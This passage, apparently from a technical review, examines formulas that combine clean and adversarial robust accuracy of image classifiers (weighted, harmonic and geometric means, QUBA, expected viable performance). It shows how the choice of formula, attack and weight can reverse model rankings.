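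The gap in clean accuracy between robust and undefended models has narrowed, most clearly on ImageNet, where the average for newly published robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. One robust ImageNet model beat its undefended counterpart by 0.39 points. On CIFAR-10, the average for new robust models was 84.56% in 2020 and 91.42% in 2024. The smallest gap to the best undefended CIFAR-10 model is 4.27 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

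Bunzel's newest models date from 2024. Later work reports gains over particular baselines, which are weaker evidence about the overall gap. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) changes the training loss and compares the result with a strong version of TRADES. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.33% to 84.50% and AutoAttack accuracy from 55.19% to 55.79%. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, the gains were 2.54 points clean and 1.12 points robust. Wang and colleagues also report a better balance than 14 related methods. By contrast, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against a combination of attacks by about five points but modestly lowered its clean accuracy.

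## Scores that combine clean and robust accuracy

A combined score matters only when one model has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy. Each formula then determines how many points of clean accuracy offset one point of robust accuracy, and this number varies widely among the usual formulas.

In the formulas below, C and A are percentages and A is a measured accuracy. Every score therefore inherits whatever overestimate the attack produced.

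### Four ways to combine them

**Weighted arithmetic mean.** Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, report a "weighted robust accuracy", or W-Robust, which they credit to Gürel and colleagues (2021):

W-Robust = (1 − w) · C + w · A

They set w, the weight on robust accuracy, to 0.5, which gives the plain average of clean and robust accuracy. The score is the share of inputs that the model gets right if an attacker has perturbed a share w of them and the rest are clean.

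**Harmonic mean.** Devaguptapu and colleagues introduced the Harmonic Robustness Score:

HRS = 2 · C · A / (C + A)

Clean and robust accuracy can be combined with a harmonic mean, which stays low when either accuracy is very low. In an arithmetic mean, a high clean accuracy can hide a low robust one. The harmonic mean has the same form as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and some papers call scores of this kind F1-robust.

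A second version has a parameter β for the importance of robust accuracy relative to clean accuracy:

HRS_β = (1 + β²) · C · A / (β² · C + A)

The role of β is easier to see in the reciprocal:

1 / HRS_β = [ 1/C + β²/A ] / (1 + β²)

With β = 2, the robust term therefore gets four fifths of the weight. For a model with C = 80 and A = 40, HRS is 53.3 with β = 1, 44.4 with β = 2, and 66.7 with β = 0.5.

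Devaguptapu and colleagues also define a per-parameter version of HRS for comparing networks of the same family. It multiplies HRS by the number of parameters in a baseline network and divides by the number in the network being scored. A network three times the size of the baseline needs three times the baseline's HRS to get the same per-parameter score. That is impossible if the baseline's HRS is above 33.3, because HRS cannot exceed 100.

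**Geometric mean.** For two accuracies this is √(C · A). Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, use a geometric mean in their Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff (ART) score, but with a different measure of robustness:

ART = √( C · ACR )

For each test image, a certification method finds the largest budget, up to a cap ε_max, at which it can prove that the label stays correct. This budget is the image's certified radius, which is zero if the model misclassifies the image. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of these radii divided by ε_max.

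**Ratio.** A/C is the share of initially correct images that survive the attack. *Beyond Accuracy* builds its robustness measure from ratios of this kind.

### What the certified radius adds

Unlike A, which describes a single budget, ACR depends on a range of budgets. The ten images from the first section are 0, 0, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 steps of 1/255 from their nearest error. With a cap of 8/255, every distance above 8 counts as 8, so the sum is 55 and the mean is 5.5. Dividing by 8 gives an ACR of 68.75%, which equals the average height of the accuracy curve between ε = 0 and ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is the curve's height at the end of that range, which is only 50%.

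With C = 80% and a perfect certification method, ART would be 74.2%. Nurlanov and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values for each input through the network and computes a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction stays correct throughout the input ranges. The computed ranges are wider than they need to be, so a certified radius is often much smaller than the true distance. A robust network that this method cannot certify at all has an ART of zero.

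Nurlanov and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because rescaling the radius cannot change the order of the models. Suppose one model has C = 80 and ACR = 20, and another has C = 70 and ACR = 35. Their arithmetic means are 50 and 52.5, so the second model ranks higher. If the radii are divided by a number twice as large, the ACRs fall to 10 and 17.5, the arithmetic means become 45 and 43.75, and the first model ranks higher. ART, the geometric mean, falls from 40.0 and 49.5 to 28.3 and 35.0, so the second model ranks higher on either scale.

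This argument works well for a radius, whose scale is a convention, but less well for C and A, which are both shares of the same test images. It also applies only to the division by ε_max. Raising the cap itself gives large radii more weight, which can change how the models rank under any of the means.

Nurlanov and colleagues use ART both to select a model and to report results. Their training loss mixes an ordinary term with a certified one, and varying the mixture gives a curve of clean accuracy against ACR. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, their method reaches an ACR of 18%, compared with 9% for the baseline. This doubling of ACR raises ART by a factor of only √2, from about 26% to 37%.

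### Hard cases

Extreme models show what each formula rewards. The scores in this table are calculated. The first row is an undefended network that Zhao, Wang and Wei tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. The second row is the same network if the attack had failed on 1% of the images. The last row is Pan and Yao's PGD training with weight averaging.

| Model | C | A | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | A/C |
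|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 93.35 | 0 | 46.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, if A were 1% | 93.35 | 1 | 47.18 | 9.66 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| Always answers "frog" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| PGD training with averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 66.43 | 64.49 | 62.60 | 0.61 |

With the arithmetic mean, the undefended network scores 46.68 even though it resists no attacks, which can put it ahead of networks that do resist some. Zhao, Wang and Wei also trained the same small design on Tiny-ImageNet, where the undefended version scored 31.05 with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. A TRADES network kept 12.82% accuracy under AutoAttack but scored only 28.32, because its clean accuracy was 18 points lower. Two of the other eight defended networks also scored below the undefended one.

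The harmonic and geometric means give the undefended network zero, which seems right for a test of robustness. But they also rank it below the classifier that always answers "frog", even though the undefended network is useful whenever nobody attacks and the "frog" classifier is never useful. They also cannot distinguish a good undefended network from a bad one, since both score zero.

The second row shows a practical weakness of the geometric mean: when robust accuracy is near zero, the score depends heavily on how thorough the attack was. If the attack misses 100 of 10,000 images, the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 9.66, while the harmonic mean rises by about two points and the arithmetic mean by half a point.

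The ratio has a more serious flaw, because a model can improve it by getting worse. A classifier that ignores its input gets a perfect 1. In the ten-image example, C = 80% and A = 50%, so the ratio is 0.625. If the classifier also starts to misclassify the clean versions of the three images that the attack already breaks, C drops to 50%, A stays the same and the ratio rises to 1. With a faulty attack, the ratio can even exceed 1. Kurakin and colleagues' network with label leaking, which had 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% under FGSM, would get 1.16.

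Under the other three formulas, a model cannot score higher by becoming less accurate. Each formula is a mean that rises whenever C or A rises, as long as neither is zero. The top-scoring model therefore always lies on the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. The choice of mean only affects which model on the front scores highest.

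### The price of a point of robust accuracy

For small changes, calculus gives the number of points of clean accuracy that make up for losing one point of robust accuracy:

| Score | Exchange rate | At C = 82.36, A = 50.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, w = 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean | C/A | 1.63 |
| Harmonic mean | (C/A)² | 2.66 |
| HRS_β | β² · (C/A)² | 10.64 with β = 2 |

The exchange rate between robust and clean accuracy is constant only for the arithmetic mean. For the other means, it depends on the model and grows as robust accuracy falls. DARTS, one of the undefended networks that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested, had 97.03% clean accuracy and 7.09% accuracy under PGD. At those accuracies, a small gain in robust accuracy raises HRS about 187 times as much as an equal gain in clean accuracy, so HRS ranks such networks almost entirely by their accuracy under PGD.

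Devaguptapu and colleagues set β = 1 because they have no particular preference between the two accuracies, but a one-point change in the lower accuracy still affects the score more than a one-point change in the higher one. Since A cannot exceed C, the lower one is always robust accuracy, unless the two are equal.

### A ranking that depends on the formula and the attack

The CIFAR-10 results in the FastAT Benchmark contain a close case. Under AutoAttack, only three of Pan and Yao's 21 methods are on the Pareto front: PGD training with weight averaging, PGD training without it, and GAT. GAT is a fast method that uses guided adversarial examples to smooth the loss. PGD training without averaging comes last of the three on every mean, which leaves two candidates. The accuracies here are Pan and Yao's, and the scores are calculations from them:

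| | GAT | PGD training with averaging | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.10 | 82.36 | |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 49.15 | 50.49 | |
| Arithmetic mean | 67.13 | 66.43 | GAT |
| Geometric mean | 64.67 | 64.49 | GAT |
| Harmonic mean | 62.31 | 62.60 | PGD training |

GAT gains 2.74 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.34 points of robust accuracy, or 2.04 clean points gained for each robust point lost. At these accuracies, that trade raises the arithmetic and geometric means but lowers the harmonic mean, so the harmonic mean reverses the ranking.

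Changing the attack reverses the ranking again. Under PGD-50, robust accuracy is 53.81% for GAT and 54.17% for PGD training with averaging, and the harmonic means are 65.93 and 65.35. Relative to AutoAttack, PGD-50 overstates robust accuracy by 4.66 points for GAT and 3.68 for PGD training. That difference of about one point is enough to change which method has the higher harmonic mean.

Replacing AutoAttack with PGD-50 moves PGD training with averaging from first to eighth among the 21 methods by harmonic mean, and LIET takes first place with 66.09. PGD training also drops off the Pareto front, because the single-step method FGSM-PCO now beats it on both accuracies, though by only 0.01 points under attack. Two papers could therefore use the same networks and the same formula but recommend different training methods because one evaluated with AutoAttack and the other with PGD-50.

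The harmonic gap of 0.29 points under AutoAttack is also small compared with the variation between training runs. Over Pan and Yao's three runs, the standard deviations are 0.15 points for both AutoAttack accuracies, 0.13 for GAT's clean accuracy and 0.32 for that of PGD training. If these variations are independent, the harmonic gap between single runs of the two methods has a standard deviation of about 0.19 points, so one new run of each could reverse their order. The methods differ much more clearly in their individual accuracies. Their AutoAttack accuracies are 1.34 points apart, about nine times the standard deviation of either figure.

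Larger reversals are possible when the attacks disagree more. Devaguptapu and colleagues call their choice of PGD arbitrary and say that any other attack could replace it in HRS. In their CIFAR-10 results, DenseNet-169 has an HRS of 41.06 and NSGA-Net has 19.92. With FGSM in place of PGD, the scores would be 68.41 and 78.59, so NSGA-Net would rank higher.

### When the score also selects the model

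Zhao, Wang and Wei developed B-MTARD, a distillation method that trains a student network to match the outputs of two trained teacher networks. The student learns from a teacher with high clean accuracy on clean images and from a robust teacher on adversarial images. The method adjusts each teacher's influence throughout training so that neither dominates.

For every method they compared, they kept the version of the network with the best W-Robust score. These are four of their CIFAR-10 results, with A measured by AutoAttack. The harmonic means were calculated for this report. RSLAD is a distillation method with a single robust teacher.

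| Training | C | A | W-Robust | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.57 | 0 | 47.29 | 0 |
| PGD training | 84.20 | 43.49 | 63.85 | 57.36 |
| RSLAD | 83.99 | 50.98 | 67.49 | 63.45 |
| B-MTARD | 88.20 | 47.44 | 67.82 | 61.70 |

B-MTARD has the best W-Robust score under AutoAttack in all six tested combinations of image set and network design, but it never has the best harmonic mean. In the combination shown here, it ranks first of nine defended networks by W-Robust score and fifth by harmonic mean.

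This doesn't make B-MTARD a bad method. It trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy, which improves a score that counts a point of each equally but doesn't improve the harmonic mean. Selecting the networks by harmonic mean might have produced different versions that did better on that score. But a reader who sees only the combined column could easily miss that B-MTARD is 3.54 points less robust than RSLAD.

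### The robustness measure in *Beyond Accuracy*

*Beyond Accuracy* combines many more than two measures. It compares 326 publicly available ImageNet models on nine qualities:

- clean accuracy
- robustness to adversarial attacks
- robustness to ordinary image damage, such as blur
- robustness to a change of domain, such as from photographs to sketches
- calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right
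- class balance, or how evenly the model performs across classes
- object focus, reliance on the object instead of the background
- shape bias, reliance on shape instead of texture
- the number of parameters

For adversarial robustness, let F and P be a model's accuracies under FGSM and PGD. The measure is the geometric mean of their ratios to clean accuracy:

AR = √( (F/C) · (P/C) ) = √(F · P) / C

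A model with C = 80%, F = 40% and P = 10% keeps half of its accuracy under FGSM and an eighth under PGD. AR is the geometric mean of these two ratios, 0.25, while their plain average would be 0.31. The paper uses the geometric mean so that a measure with larger values doesn't overshadow one with smaller values, and it divides by C to make robustness depend less on clean accuracy.

The appendix gives a budget of 8/255 for both attacks, twice the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and ten steps for PGD, starting from the clean image. The printed PGD formula moves each value by the full budget at every step and has no projection, so following it literally could move a value by 80/255 over ten steps. The formula is probably a shorthand, because the paper cites the Torchattacks library for its settings, and that library's PGD has a separate step size.

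### The QUBA score

The nine qualities have different units, so *Beyond Accuracy* converts each one to a number of standard deviations from the average model. The QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) is a weighted average of the results:

QUBA = (1 / Σᵢ wᵢ) · Σᵢ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's value for quality i, while μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that quality over the collection, excluding the top and bottom 10% of models. Calibration error and the number of parameters count negatively. The three kinds of robustness each have a weight of 1/3, object focus and shape bias each have 1/2, and the other four qualities each have 1. The weights add up to 6, so clean accuracy makes up a sixth of the score and adversarial robustness an eighteenth.

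The researchers considered averaging each model's ranks instead, but ranks don't show how large the differences are, and adding new models would change the existing models' ranks. With fixed means and standard deviations, a model's QUBA score stays the same when others are added. To check that the collection was large enough, the researchers drew 100 models at random, recalculated the means and standard deviations, and ranked all 326 models again. Over five such draws, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

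Standardising also determines how much AR offsets a loss of clean accuracy, though this is less visible than in a formula with only C and A. One standard deviation is 0.03 for clean accuracy and 0.11 for AR. With the default weights, one percentage point of clean accuracy counts as much as 0.11 of AR, so a model that loses one point has to keep another 11% of its clean accuracy under attack to make up for it.

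That rate is unfavourable to adversarial training. For the 11 matched pairs from the previous section, the average loss of clean accuracy lowers the QUBA score by 0.44 points and the average gain in AR raises it by 0.20, by calculation. Other qualities also change, but these two changes together lower the adversarially trained models' scores.

QUBA's separate accuracy term protects it from the main weakness of the ratio. On ImageNet, a classifier that gives every image the same answer has an AR of 1, which adds about 0.4 points to its score, but its clean accuracy of 0.1% subtracts more than 4 points.

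The five highest QUBA scores range from 0.94 to 1.08, and none of the five models were adversarially trained. EVA02-B/14, a transformer trained first on unlabelled images and then on labelled ones, has the highest score, 1.08. Its adversarial robustness (AR) is 0.21, just above the mean of 0.19, so AR contributes only about 0.01 to its score.

### What changes with AutoAttack

*Beyond Accuracy* repeats the evaluation with AutoAttack in place of FGSM and PGD. The two robustness measures have a rank correlation of 0.64 across the collection. In nearly all the comparisons between kinds of training and design, the same group comes out ahead, and every statistically significant correlation between qualities leads to the same conclusion. The sizes of the differences change much more. This table gives the average robustness of matched groups of models:

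| Compared with ordinary training | Models per group | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| A1, a 600-epoch recipe | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Learning first without labels, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Learning without labels on some data, with labels on the rest | 13 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |

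The A1 recipe shows most clearly how weak attacks can overstate the robustness of undefended models. It uses long training, strong image augmentation and a multi-label loss, but no adversarial examples. Its models look almost as robust as adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD, but under AutoAttack they keep only 5% of their clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained models keep 68%.

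A1 training seems to produce the large gain under FGSM and PGD mainly by making the loss harder for these attacks to follow, perhaps because the multi-label loss leaves cross-entropy with less useful gradients. The paper suggests instead that the training moves the decision boundaries further from the images, but if that were the main reason, AutoAttack should also have found a large gain.

In the table, adversarially trained models keep more of their accuracy under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger test at any given budget. The AutoAttack budget was therefore probably smaller, perhaps RobustBench's 4/255. If so, the correlation of 0.64 reflects a change of budget as well as a change of attack. The collapse of the undefended models would also be stronger evidence of their vulnerability, because a smaller budget should have made the attack easier to withstand.

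Under AutoAttack, the top five models by QUBA change completely. All five are adversarially trained, with scores from 1.27 to 1.45. Standardisation causes this change. The mean robustness over the collection falls from about 0.2 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03, so a model that keeps 0.72 of its clean accuracy is almost 23 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a weight of one eighteenth, this adds about 1.26 points, most of the top model's 1.45.

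*Beyond Accuracy* keeps FGSM and PGD because it considers AutoAttack less suitable for its benchmark. AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to an accuracy below 0.1, so it hardly distinguishes them, and the few robust models then dominate the combined ranking. The paper acknowledges that different weights could easily correct the ranking. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack changes images enough for detectors to pick up and that its results depend on image resolution.

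If nearly all undefended models have almost no robustness at the chosen budget, low scores for all of them are correct, though it is understandable to want a measure that separates the models in a study of nine qualities. The larger differences under FGSM and PGD may still be informative about the shape of the loss, but a reader choosing a robust model could mistake an A1 model's 0.47 for real protection.

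One quality dominates the ranking because of how the scores are scaled, and this can be fixed without using a weaker attack. A standard deviation of 0.03 is only possible if the set has hardly any adversarially trained models, so trimming the top 10% must have removed nearly all of them. The score then measures the robust models against the small spread among the others. Calculating the standard deviation from all 326 models, or capping each quality at a few standard deviations, would keep AutoAttack in the score and stop one quality from deciding the order.

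## How much weight robust accuracy should get

In the weighted average (1 − w) · C + w · A, w is the weight on robust accuracy. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.5 because they treat accuracy and robustness as equally important. With that weight, B-MTARD scores higher than RSLAD on CIFAR-10, but RSLAD scores higher for any w above 0.54. "Equally important" is too vague to settle whether w should be 0.5 or 0.6, so w needs a more definite meaning.

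### The weight as a share of attacked inputs

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) derives the weighted average from a game between an attacker, who decides whether to attack, and a defender, who picks a model. If the attacker alters a share w of the inputs, the weighted average is the model's expected accuracy. A model with C = 80% and A = 50% would get 77% of its inputs right if the attacker altered a tenth of them.

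This reading rests on three premises:

1. Attacks fall on inputs at random, so attacked inputs are no more fragile than the rest.
2. An error on an attacked input costs as much as any other error.
3. The attack used to measure A is the one the model will face.

Under these premises, a defended model is worth using only if the attacked share is greater than

ΔC / (ΔC + ΔA)

where ΔC is the clean accuracy it gives up and ΔA is the robust accuracy it gains. For Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 networks, Samsinger and colleagues put this break-even share at about 17%. (The PGD-20 accuracies quoted earlier give nearer 16%.) They also argue that attacks are so cheap and so rarely punished that a rational attacker will alter every input within reach. The share therefore depends on how many inputs attackers can reach, which they think may be as low as 1%. At 1%, the undefended network is the better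 choice.

### Attackers who choose their inputs

An attacker who knows the model can tell which inputs are vulnerable. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, built attacks that concentrate on the more vulnerable images. Under these attacks, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 53.38% to 19.78%. Giving vulnerable images more weight in training raised accuracy under these attacks only to 23.62%.

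In the ten-image example, the classifier got eight images right, and three of those were fragile. If an attacker alters two of the ten images at random, the classifier gets 7.4 right on average. If the attacker picks two fragile ones, the classifier gets six right. In general, a selective attacker who can alter a share w of the images lowers accuracy to C − w until the fragile images run out, and to A after that.

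This doesn't always justify more weight on robust accuracy. As long as a model has more fragile images than the attacker can alter, each attack turns one correct answer into a wrong one. If that is true of both models, the one with higher clean accuracy remains more accurate under attack.

The best reply is that many attackers can't choose their starting input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attackers who can from those who have to use a given one. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, has to get that match past the copyright detector and can't substitute an easier video. For attackers like this, selecting test images at random is a reasonable approximation, provided that the images resemble what the attackers want to send.

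### Errors that cost different amounts

Carlini and colleagues point out that an error on an attacked input can matter more or less than an ordinary error, depending on the use. They say any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are unlikely and their consequences mild. But in malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

Unequal costs can go into the weight. Suppose attackers alter a share p of the inputs, and an error on one of these costs k times as much as an ordinary error. The model with the lowest expected cost is then the one with the highest weighted average at

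w = p · k / (1 − p + p · k)

With p = 1% and k = 100, w is about 0.50. A weight of one half therefore suits both a system where attacks are rare but very harmful and one where attackers alter half of all inputs.

A single k isn't enough if the harm from an error depends on both the true class and the predicted class. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) lets users set a separate weight for each such pair and uses those weights to average robustness. That average could replace A in the score.

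### Attacks that differ from the measured one

Real attackers may be weaker than AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues also ran Square Attack with only 100 queries per image, which left B-MTARD with 79.82% accuracy and RSLAD with 72.47%. Against such an attacker, B-MTARD is more accurate than RSLAD on both clean and attacked images, so its combined score is higher whatever weight robust accuracy gets.

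Real attackers may also ignore the limit on how much each pixel can change. Gilmer and colleagues note that video pirates crop the footage or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is weak evidence of how well a model handles such changes.

The formula works with any attack, and Samsinger and colleagues give a separate robust accuracy for each pair of model and attack. A developer who expects cropping can measure accuracy on cropped images and use that as A. If the attacker's methods are unknown, AutoAttack gives a cautious estimate for attackers who stay inside the box, but not a guaranteed minimum.

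### The same score without an attacker

The weighted average also has a meaning that doesn't depend on how often attacks happen. Splitting w · A into A − (1 − w) · A gives

(1 − w) · C + w · A = A + (1 − w) · (C − A)

Here A is the share of inputs that the model gets right even under attack, and C − A is the share that it gets right only without an attack. In the score, a robust correct answer counts as 1, a fragile one as 1 − w, and a wrong answer as 0. With w = 0.5, the ten-image classifier scores 5 + 0.5 · 3 = 6.5 out of ten.

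Someone who rejects all three premises can still use w to mean the share of value that a correct answer loses if an attacker could overturn it. This choice of w is a value judgment, and no measurement can show that it is correct.

### The break-even weight for two methods

The harmonic mean and the plain average disagreed about GAT and PGD training with weight averaging. GAT has 85.10% clean accuracy and 49.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.36% and 50.49% for PGD training. The two weighted averages are equal at

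w = 2.74 / (2.74 + 1.34) ≈ 0.67

GAT scores higher below this weight, and PGD training scores higher above it. GAT's share of robust correct answers is 1.34 points lower than PGD training's, and its share of fragile ones is 4.08 points higher. GAT therefore scores higher if a fragile answer is worth more than about a third as much as a robust one.

Near these accuracies, the geometric mean trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy at the same rate as a weighted average with w of about 0.63. For the harmonic mean, the equivalent w is about 0.74. The break-even weight lies between these two values, which also explains why the two means disagreed earlier.

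Changing a premise moves the break-even point a long way:

| Assumptions | GAT is better if attackers alter less than |
|---|---|
| Random attacks, equal costs, AutoAttack accuracy | 67% of inputs |
| The same, with PGD-50 accuracy | 88% |
| Attackers pick fragile images | 35% |
| Errors on attacked inputs cost 10 times as much | 17% |
| Errors on attacked inputs cost 100 times as much | 2% |

Training noise matters less. If the variations that Pan and Yao report are independent, the break-even weight computed from a single run of each method has a standard deviation of about 0.04.

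For an app that sorts holiday photos, the weight w on robust accuracy is close to zero, because hardly anyone has a reason to attack the app and a mistake puts a picture in the wrong album. At that weight, GAT beats PGD training by almost 2.7 points, but an undefended network would be better than either. Zhao and colleagues tested an undefended network with the same basic design, which had 94.57% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. It beats GAT for any w below about 0.16, so a comparison that includes only defended models can miss the best choice.

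If 5% of uploads to a prohibited-image filter come from people trying to evade it, and each miss is 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, w is 0.84. PGD training scores only 0.7 points higher at that weight. These uploaders may also choose their images or make changes outside the perturbation box, so testing the filter against realistic evasion could matter more than choosing between the two methods.

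### Why a training coefficient is a different quantity

Many training losses also contain a coefficient that balances clean and adversarial examples. It multiplies losses, which have different scales from accuracies, and it affects the final accuracies only indirectly, through training, so it is not the weight on robust accuracy.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) shows how indirect the effect can be. Its training method leaves an image clean with probability M / (M + N) and otherwise picks one of N perturbation budgets. Raising M from 1 to 2 makes clean images more common. These are the resulting CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent:

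| Network | M | ε = 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 92.08 | 86.44 | 80.44 | 66.69 | 43.45 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 92.77 | 87.01 | 80.58 | 66.83 | 44.85 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 | 94.19 | 88.98 | 82.62 | 69.40 | 48.27 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 94.56 | 88.49 | 82.32 | 68.87 | 46.63 |

More clean training raised the smaller network's accuracy at every budget, including 8/255. It also raised the wider network's clean accuracy, but lowered its accuracy at every nonzero budget.

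B-MTARD changes its loss weights during training but keeps the evaluation weight separate, at 0.5. In the TRADES results quoted earlier, β = 3 gives the highest plain average of the two accuracies, even though β = 1 gives both loss terms the same coefficient. A developer should therefore choose w first, based on the expected use, and then try several training coefficients to see which gives the best score on held-out images.

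### Comparing models without a weight

A Pareto front narrows the 21 CIFAR-10 methods in the FastAT Benchmark to three but doesn't show which of the three to choose. Plain PGD training stays on the front only because its clean accuracy is 0.25 points above GAT's. If the undefended network were also a candidate, some other model would have a higher weighted average than plain PGD training at every w. The front also depends on which measures are compared. Pan and Yao use training time and AutoAttack accuracy, and their front has five methods.

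RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy and lists clean accuracy beside it. This order corresponds to w = 1, so a model that leads by 0.1 points in robust accuracy ranks higher no matter how much clean accuracy it loses. However, readers can see both numbers and apply their own weight. Bunzel would also list the accuracy of an undefended model, because a reader who sees only a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether making the model robust lowered it by two points or ten.

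Setting **a minimum clean accuracy** makes sense when the application requires one. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* maximises cost-weighted robustness among settings that meet such a minimum. The drawback is that a small increase in the minimum can rule out a more robust method. Among the three methods on the front, a minimum of 82% selects PGD training with averaging, and a minimum of 85% selects GAT. Raising the minimum to 85.2% leaves only plain PGD training, which is 4.82 points less robust than GAT.

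**Accuracy curves** show accuracy at several perturbation budgets. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed them to replace measures at a single budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a strong reason to use them: for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, there are data on which one classifier is more robust throughout the first set and another is more robust throughout the second. The accuracy ranking of the two wide networks in the table above reverses between ε = 0 and ε = 1/255.

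Curves needn't take much more computation. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack designed to find the smallest successful change to each image gives the whole curve at once, because the tester only has to sort the changes by size. With PGD, the tester can search for the smallest successful budget on each image.

### Expected viable performance

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, turn a curve into one number while ignoring accuracy that is too low to be useful. Their example is a handwriting reader for sorting mail, whose mistakes cost more than the labour it saves once more than 5% of its answers are wrong. Let a(ε) be accuracy at budget ε, τ the lowest useful accuracy, and D the budget at which accuracy first drops below τ. Then

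EVP = area under a(ε) from ε = 0 to D

The ten-image classifier is 80% accurate for budgets up to three steps of 1/255, 70% from three to five steps, 60% from five to seven, and 50% beyond that. Its EVP is 0.8 · 3 + 0.7 · 2 + 0.6 · 2 = 5.0 steps with τ = 60%, and 3.8 steps with τ = 70%.

The threshold can change which training budget looks best. Using τ = 70%, McCoppin and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained at different budgets, measured in straight-line distance. A network trained at 0.5 had a higher EVP than networks trained at larger budgets, whose gains came mostly where accuracy was already below 70%. The researchers say that ARA, an older score that measures the whole area above chance, would favour the larger budgets. ROBY, another older score, also uses a threshold, but measures only how much of a fixed range of budgets keeps accuracy above it.

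Their default thresholds, 25% accuracy for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand, seem too low for practical use. A user should choose τ to suit the application.

EVP still involves a choice of weights, because it counts every budget up to D equally. It is one case of a general formula that averages accuracy over a probability distribution of perturbation sizes. The weighted average of C and A is the simplest case, with probability 1 − w for no perturbation and w for the full budget.

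### For and against a single score

Someone eventually has to choose a model, and that choice implies a weight even if no one states it. A team that picks GAT over PGD training with averaging because of these two accuracies implicitly sets w below 0.67. Stating the weight lets others challenge it. *Beyond Accuracy* similarly defends its combined score by arguing that users need a recommendation and that adjustable weights let them apply their own priorities. It also shows how the top five models change when one group of qualities counts double.

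The argument against publishing a score with a fixed weight is that the people who publish it rarely know how often attackers will target a particular system or how serious an error there will be. Bunzel keeps the loss in clean accuracy separate from the gain in robustness because the trade-off has two dimensions. A published w = 0.5 also hides close results, such as B-MTARD's narrow lead over RSLAD.

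The objection is stronger for research papers, and the defence is stronger for deployment decisions. A paper can serve both purposes by reporting C and A for every model and the break-even weight for any close pair. Readers then only have to decide whether their own use calls for a higher or lower weight than that.

### What a reader needs to recompute a score

A paper that reports a combined score should state:

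- the formula and its weights, and for EVP also τ and the budgets tested
- C and A separately for each model, with the number of test images
- whether A counts images that the model already gets wrong when they are clean
- the limit on the perturbation, including how the paper measures its size
- the attack and all its settings, including steps, step size, restarts, loss and target class
- how it combines several attacks, since Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the most damaging attack for each image instead of the most damaging one overall
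- which version of each network it tested, and the rule for selecting it
- the number of training runs and the results of each, because the harmonic mean of averaged accuracies generally differs from the average of the runs' harmonic means

Code and trained weights let others go further and replace A with accuracy under a stronger attack.
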